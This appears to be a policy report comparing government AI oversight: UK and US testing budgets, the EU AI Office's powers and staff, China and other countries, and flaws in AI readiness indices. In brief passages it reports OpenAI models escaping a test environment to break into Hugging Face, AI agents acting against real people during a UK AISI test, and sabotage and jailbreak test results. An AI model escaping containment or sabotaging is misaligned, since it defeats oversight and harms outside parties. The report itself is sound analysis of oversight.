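The institute's article does not give the two spending totals. British public spending was roughly £1.35 trillion in 2025/26, so £66 million was about 0.005% of it. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year, would be about $340 million, well under half the institute's figure.

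To get $850 million from $7 trillion, British spending would have to be only about £540 billion. That is close to British departments' day-to-day budgets, which exclude state pensions, most benefits, debt interest and investment. The institute may have used this narrower total for Britain but the full federal budget for the United States. That would explain the result, but the comparison would be unfair because the federal budget includes all of those items.

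The lower figure is also flawed, because British public spending includes schools and police, which state and local governments mostly pay for in the United States. Adding their spending would bring the American total to around $11 trillion and the result to about $540 million. A reasonable range is therefore $340–540 million, depending on which governments are counted. Even $340 million is 34 times the centre's appropriation.

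### Spending per developer and per model

Spending per developer might seem a fairer measure, because a testing body with more companies to watch needs more money. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names eight companies in connection with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. All except Mistral, which is French, are American.

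If both bodies had to watch all eight developers, Britain would have about $10 million per developer and the United States about $1.25 million, the same eight-to-one ratio as their total budgets.

Comparing budgets by counting only domestic developers makes little sense, because UK AISI spends much of its time on models from American companies. On that count, the US centre would have $1.4 million for each of seven American companies. Britain would have $81 million, more than 50 times as much per developer, for Google DeepMind alone, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

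Spending per model tested would be a more useful measure, but neither body's budget comes with a yearly count of completed tests. As a rough substitute, the budgets can be divided by the 95 notable models Epoch AI counted worldwide for 2025. Britain's budget that year was about $930,000 per model, and the centre's appropriation was about $105,000. Neither body could have tested all 95 in depth, so each will have spent more per model on those it chose.

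Even an exact cost per model could mislead, because a body that switched entirely to light automated tests would spend less on each model and learn less about it. Governments would do better to publish how many models they tested at each depth.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has given its AI Office powers that neither Britain nor the United States has. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and include the frontier models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that officials would normally use in order:

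1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a company to hand over technical documents and information about its training data.
2. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the office can order a company to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market.

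The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. If a company offers to address a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Other parts of the AI Act are behind schedule. The dates below come mainly from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

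| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026; some existing systems had until 2 December |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

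The postponement came from the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July. It gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. So claims that the EU has postponed the AI Act are wrong about frontier models.

The office first used the power that needs the fewest technical staff, the power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale dangers, received additional questions.

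The EU AI Act may not cover some of the most worrying AI behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

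Using these powers could also carry political risks. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials may hesitate to fine an American AI company even if they have a strong case.

### How many people enforce the EU's rules

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only about half worked in the two units most involved in enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The office has grown slowly from the more than 125 staff listed on an earlier European Commission page.

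The number of technical specialists is smaller still. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That suggests between 20 and 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI. They can call on the panel of 60 independent scientists, who are not full-time employees of the office.

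Critics have long wanted a bigger team. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the two units needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees in the 2027 budget, which would bring the two units to about 110.

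The office's work is also growing. According to a European Parliament summary of the amended law, the office will have sole responsibility for certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. Christoph explains that these are systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The amended law requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff, money and technical resources, but what counts as adequate is open to dispute.

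Legal powers can partly make up for a shortage of staff. UK AISI has to find a model's flaws largely through its own work, while the EU can order a company to hand over its evidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, argues that the EU's AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, but those staff must still be able to tell from a company's evidence when its tests are weak.

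National governments are even less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for the AI Act. This could undermine the rules on high-risk uses when they apply, but it should not weaken supervision of frontier models, which is the Commission's job.

### China's division of the work

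China has no single counterpart to UK AISI. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. No other leading AI country comes as close to requiring government approval before release. But the assessments mostly cover chatbots' answers, including on politics. Officials skilled at finding forbidden text may not be able to tell whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

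Another agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, is responsible for standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the agency led work on 29 general standards with companies and research institutes. It also coordinated 15 technical bodies that developed 49 standards for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. This is good evidence that China has many people drafting international standards, although the count comes from the regulator itself and most of these standards have little to do with frontier models.

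China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still had no single national law devoted to AI. The government also plans safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, found no timetable.

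The promise adds no testers or money. It could help mainly by covering the period before release, where the EU's law is unclear. A comprehensive law might also put one agency in charge, which would reduce the risk that each agency assumes another has checked a dangerous model.

China's AI oversight experts are spread across several agencies, so cutting one agency's budget would leave the others' experts in place. A similar cut at UK AISI could remove most of Britain's ability to test frontier models.

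### Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India

South Korea, Singapore, Japan, India and Canada have all set up AI safety institutes, mostly inside existing research organisations. South Korea's belongs to a state-funded electronics research institute, Singapore's to a university centre and Japan's to a government technology agency. India divides the work among universities and other research bodies. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, slightly less than the US centre's appropriation.

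A small institute can start cheaply by sharing a host's staff and computers, but its capacity is then hard to measure. A university researcher who spends one day a week on model testing might appear in one country's headcount and not in another's. Launch budgets are also a poor guide to how many people can test a frontier model today.

Legal powers vary less than the oversight bodies themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is one of the broadest AI laws outside the EU, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. Both laws give foreign developers much less reason to cooperate than EU law does, because the EU can fine them 3% of turnover.

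### Countries that only import AI

Most countries build no frontier models, so a shortage of government experts affects them mainly as buyers and users of AI. For example, a health ministry that can't test a diagnostic system may pay for one that works badly on its own patients.

Countries can only partly rely on foreign testing. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often have to use systems trained on Western data, which may not suit local conditions. A British test in English could miss a safeguard that fails in Hausa. UK AISI has little reason to look for such failures, so countries where people speak Hausa may have to do it themselves.

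Countries that pass AI laws still need the staff and powers to enforce them. Okolo and Raji count 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Nigeria and Kenya were considering AI bills. Critics said the Kenyan bill lacked effective means of enforcement. A country that copied the EU's AI Act would need staff to read companies' documents, and even the EU doesn't have enough people to do this.

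Small countries also have less bargaining power. A developer shut out of the EU would lose one of the world's largest markets, but a small country that banned a model might hurt its own businesses more than the developer. Small countries could negotiate together, or require safety evidence when they buy AI for public services.

Smaller oversight bodies do not need to copy UK AISI. A handful of specialists could study other countries' evaluations and use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, to check models in local languages. This would cost far less than testing every new model and would find problems that larger institutes are likely to miss. However, losing even two or three of these specialists could end the work.

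### What the international network shares

The main forum for cooperation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that they are developing common approaches to evaluating models and documenting the results. Members have also tested models together, including in a multilingual exercise led by Singapore.

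Shared methods save money and make results easier to compare. If two institutes use different software tools and prompts, a difference in their scores may be due to the testing rather than the models.

Governments can share methods much more easily than access or secrets. Companies still arrange early access with individual governments, and a government may not want to tell ten others how a model could help someone build a weapon. The EU could eventually share useful documents that it obtains through legal requests, but companies will probably insist that it keep their most sensitive details confidential.

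Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Finland and Norway are leading a separate effort to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed on, and the EU supports it.

Such arrangements could soften the effect of cuts in any one country, as long as the remaining institutes can still get the models. Membership of the network does not guarantee that they can, because UK AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026 even though Britain and the United States were both members.

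## What country rankings measure and whether they predict safe AI

Money, staff and legal powers are each hard to compare across countries. A readiness index combines facts like these into a score or grade for how well prepared each country is to use or govern AI. If a country cut its oversight staff and then fell in such a ranking, the fall would be good evidence that the cuts did damage only if the ranking measured expertise and countries that scored well also had safer AI.

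### How an index is built

Index makers choose indicators, such as whether a country has an AI strategy. They score each indicator using documents or surveys, usually on a common scale. Then they choose a weight for each and add up the weighted scores.

Surveys depend on governments taking part and answering honestly. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 scores for the United States or Germany because neither took part. The World Bank's index of digital government combines self-reported answers from 158 economies with public data on 39 others, according to Vasconcelos, Dener and colleagues.

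Anyone can check a public document, but scoring countries from documents favours governments that publish a lot, especially in English. Some index makers also reuse other organisations' indices, so a bias in one index can spread to others. *Data Critique*, a web page about the Government AI Readiness Index, lists several indices among the inputs for the 2024 edition's infrastructure scores.

Which country comes first in a ranking can depend on how its parts are weighted. In the 2025 edition of the same index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy Oxford Insights put the United States first with 88.36 points out of 100 and Britain third with 77.75. Of the index's six parts, Britain scores higher than the United States on the two closest to oversight, Governance and Resilience, but lower on AI Infrastructure and on Development and Diffusion, which covers the AI industry and its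 workforce.

For a simple example, let O be a country's average score on the two oversight pillars and I its average on the two industry pillars. Britain has 87.8 for O and 70.5 for I, while the United States has 80.4 and 90.0. If *w* is the weight given to oversight, the total is:

w × O + (1 − w) × I

| Weight on oversight | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.8 | 87.6 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 85.2 |
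| 80% | 84.3 | 82.3 |

Britain takes the lead once oversight counts for more than about 72% of the total, so a different judgment of how much oversight matters can change the ranking even if neither country changes.

The actual weights favour industry. If the two industry pillars count for 25% each, Governance and Public Sector Adoption for 15% each, and Policy Capacity and Resilience for 10% each, the calculated totals for the United States, France, Britain, Canada and Brazil match the published ones to within 0.01 points. With those weights, the United States could damage its oversight badly enough to lose 50 of its 82.5 points for Governance and still rank first.

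A country's rank can also change because the method changes. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the 2025 edition. Iida and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of Chinese progress, and think China's true position is probably even higher because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. But they also changed what the index measured, from how ready a government was to use AI in public services to how far it could use AI to benefit the public, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects real progress.

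Scoring errors can also change a country's rank. Oxford Insights replaced the version of its Government AI Readiness Index published in December 2025 because some scores were wrong. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) had reported the country in 49th place, but the corrected table puts it 43rd.

### The 24-country assessment of November 2026

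The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closest to measuring oversight of frontier models, and it avoids the problem of weighting. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using public information available by 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators in six dimensions, including "technical safety and evaluation".

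For each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Every tier has its own conditions. The researchers start at S and work down until they reach a tier whose conditions the country meets. A country therefore cannot make up for a missing essential by collecting minor points. These are the rules for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave:

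| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Published red-team results for particular models, published tests of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessment before release |
| A | Both kinds of published results; or system tests, arrangements for assessment before release and official guidance on methods |
| B | Published red-team results; or arrangements for assessment before release plus either system tests or official guidance |
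| C | Any one of system tests, arrangements for assessment before release, or official guidance |
| D | None of these |

The report describes countries in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The country counts below are approximate because the report mostly gives rounded shares.

| Indicator | Share in tier S or A | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | 16 |
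| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half | 13 or more |
| Safety research | Nearly half | 11 |
| Adversarial testing | Fewer than 40% | 9 or fewer |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | 6 |
| Control over how AI is deployed | About a fifth | 5 |

Countries are strongest on the institutions and organisation dimension, which covers laws, coordinating bodies and standards. They do worse at work that needs specialists. The report links uneven progress in safety research and red-teaming to the need for expert teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. This fits the view that expertise is scarcer than rules, although the assessment cannot show what happens when a country loses that expertise.

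The 13 high-income countries do better overall than the eight upper-middle-income ones. A third group, made up of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, does about as well overall as the second, but three countries are too few to support conclusions about poorer countries in general.

The report lists countries alphabetically within income groups and shows each country's tiers in a grid, with no total. It says its sample is not "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". Converting the letters to numbers and averaging them would require assuming, for example, that moving from C to B on public consultation is worth as much as moving from B to A on testing models, and the tier rules give no basis for that assumption.

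The grades also describe countries rather than governments. The researchers count publications by companies, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards alone should earn the United States at least an A for adversarial testing. France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU laws, even though the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules on frontier models. A "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a government that tests models in secret, as the US National Security Agency may do, gets no credit.

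The graders' affiliations also matter. The World Internet Conference (2025) describes itself as an international organisation and has its headquarters in Beijing. Its founders in 2022 included China's national computer emergency response body and GSMA, a mobile industry association. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote most of the report, though one of its three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which all have an interest in how governments regulate AI. These ties don't show that the grades favour China, and critics can check the grades against the published rules.

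### What the other indices measure

Most other indices measure something broader than oversight, or something else. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on how well they protect people's rights, using data up to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100. It separately checked whether governments carried out their policies, and found evidence of this in only 55% of cases with an active policy framework. Just 28 countries had an independent oversight body. The index does not assess AI systems or companies, so it provides little evidence of whether anyone can test a frontier model.

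*AGILE Index 2025* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines measures of AI development with measures of governance. At least five of its researchers also helped write the World Internet Conference report, so similar findings about a country in both would be weaker confirmation than similar findings from separate teams.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Stanford University publish two more. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares earlier editions of most of these indices, and the last three rows of the table rely on that comparison.

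| Index | Countries | What it mainly measures | Place of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | 24 | Governance of frontier AI | Central |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | 135 | Protection of people's rights | Large, but little on testing models |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 | Governments' ability to use and promote AI | About a quarter of the score |
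| AGILE Index, 2025 | Up to 40 | AI development and governance | Mixed with development |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 174 | How well economies and workers could adapt | Small |
| Stanford AI Vibrancy Tool | 36 | Research, notable models and industry | Very small |

The same country can therefore rank high in one index and much lower in another. Italy is among the leaders in the Global Index on Responsible AI but 25th in the Government AI Readiness Index. Levy Yeyati found China second in Stanford's tool but much lower in the IMF's. In December 2025 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called China "number one" in AI preparedness among emerging economies. She was citing an internal assessment, and a country can lead emerging economies but still have a modest rank worldwide.

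Levy Yeyati measured this disagreement with correlations, where 1 means two indices agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation across seven indices was only 0.33. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices agreed closely, at 0.93. Stanford's tool and the Global Index on Responsible AI correlated at −0.44, so countries that did well in one tended to do badly in the other.

Some of the disagreement between the indices is less serious than it looks, because they cover different years and rank different numbers of countries. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, for example, but one index ranks only 36 countries. Still, the indices' measures of innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58, so they disagree even when they are meant to measure similar things.

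### A silent testing body and a law without staff

These indices would miss the change if a government kept its testing body but stopped it from publishing, as the United States largely did in June 2026.

The World Internet Conference counts reports and enforcement from January 2024 onwards. A single official report from 2024 fully meets the publication requirement for its safety research indicator, and the US centre published enough before the halt to meet it. None of the 130 questions covers a testing body's staff numbers or whether it may publish without a minister's permission.

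A country that abolished its AI safety institute might see little effect on some of its grades. If its record on coordination and regulation were otherwise perfect, that grade would drop only from S to A, and the country would still count as having stable arrangements. Its adversarial testing grade could stay the same if companies kept publishing their own results. Its safety research grade could fall further, from S to B, if it had no other national research body or programme.

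The World Internet Conference's ranking is better at distinguishing countries that enforce their AI laws from countries that have a law but nobody to enforce it. A country with only a law gets a B for laws and policies. It gets an A only if officials have also acted on a particular AI product. But one investigation is enough, whether or not the investigators understood the product.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is probably the best of these for spotting an unenforced law, because it includes evidence of implementation. The Oxford Insights index is less helpful. Egypt, Serbia and Britain all have perfect scores for Policy Capacity. That pillar covers a government's strategy, commitment and international cooperation, so the scores may be fair, but they don't mean Egypt could test a frontier model as well as Britain can.

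Even a law with some staff to enforce it may not help the people it is meant to protect. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes this problem in cybersecurity, where assessors score countries largely by consulting officials, companies and campaign groups. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in Amman may not know that a living-room camera is sending video to somebody's phone, or where to complain about it. An assessor who checks only whether the law exists would not find this out.

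Rankings can also encourage governments to do whatever raises their score, which Levy Yeyati calls "investing for the index". Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, for example, aims for a place among the top 15 countries. A strategy document costs less than a team of testers, and several Latin American governments have published strategies in English with almost no money behind them. The evidence for these governments' motives is anecdotal.

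### Checking the indices against safety outcomes

None of the six indices appears to have been checked against safety outcomes, such as the number of AI accidents or how models perform in tests. Levy Yeyati compared the indices with each other and with national income, but not with safety. The World Internet Conference uses databases of AI incidents, but only to check whether officials responded. It is therefore still an assumption that higher-ranked countries develop safer AI.

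Incident counts are an unreliable way to test whether countries with better scores have safer AI, because a country that is good at finding incidents will look worse. Suppose country A has 100 serious incidents and reports 80% of them, while country B has 200 and reports 10%. A database would show 80 for A and only 20 for B, although B has twice as many. Since better oversight should increase reporting, countries that score higher on a good index might even have more recorded incidents.

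It is also unclear which country an incident should count against. When AI agents acted against real people during UK AISI's test in July 2026, British officials ran the test, American companies had built the models, and the targets were on the open internet. Counting the incident against Britain would penalise it for finding and disclosing the problem. It would make more sense to count it against the United States when measuring safe development, but much less when measuring British testing.

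Test results avoid some of these problems, because testers can give every model the same questions. But almost all frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so there are few countries to compare. In the US centre's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was far easier to jailbreak than the American models. That result matches any ranking that puts the United States above China, even one based on the number of data centres, so it is weak evidence that a particular index predicts safe AI.

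Models from the same country can also differ greatly. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a gap that a national score cannot explain.

Income differences also make it harder to check whether index scores predict AI incidents. In Levy Yeyati's figures, a country with twice the income per person scores about five points higher on the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, and almost six points higher on the Global Index on Responsible AI. Richer countries probably also use more AI, which creates more chances for incidents, and have more journalists and officials to record them. A link between index scores and incidents could therefore come from wealth rather than oversight.

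Researchers could try to adjust for income, but they would have few countries to work with. In a sample of 24, a correlation has to be at least about 0.4 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would miss it about 70% of the time. Failing to find a link would therefore be weak evidence that oversight makes no difference.

Measuring what oversight bodies directly affect would be more useful. Governments could report how many frontier models they tested before release, how many serious flaws they found that nobody else had, and how quickly companies fixed them. Researchers could then compare a country before and after a staff cut, which would remove many of the differences in wealth and industry. The World Internet Conference plans to publish its report every year and could add these measures, but it would need to keep its method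 stable for the comparison to work.
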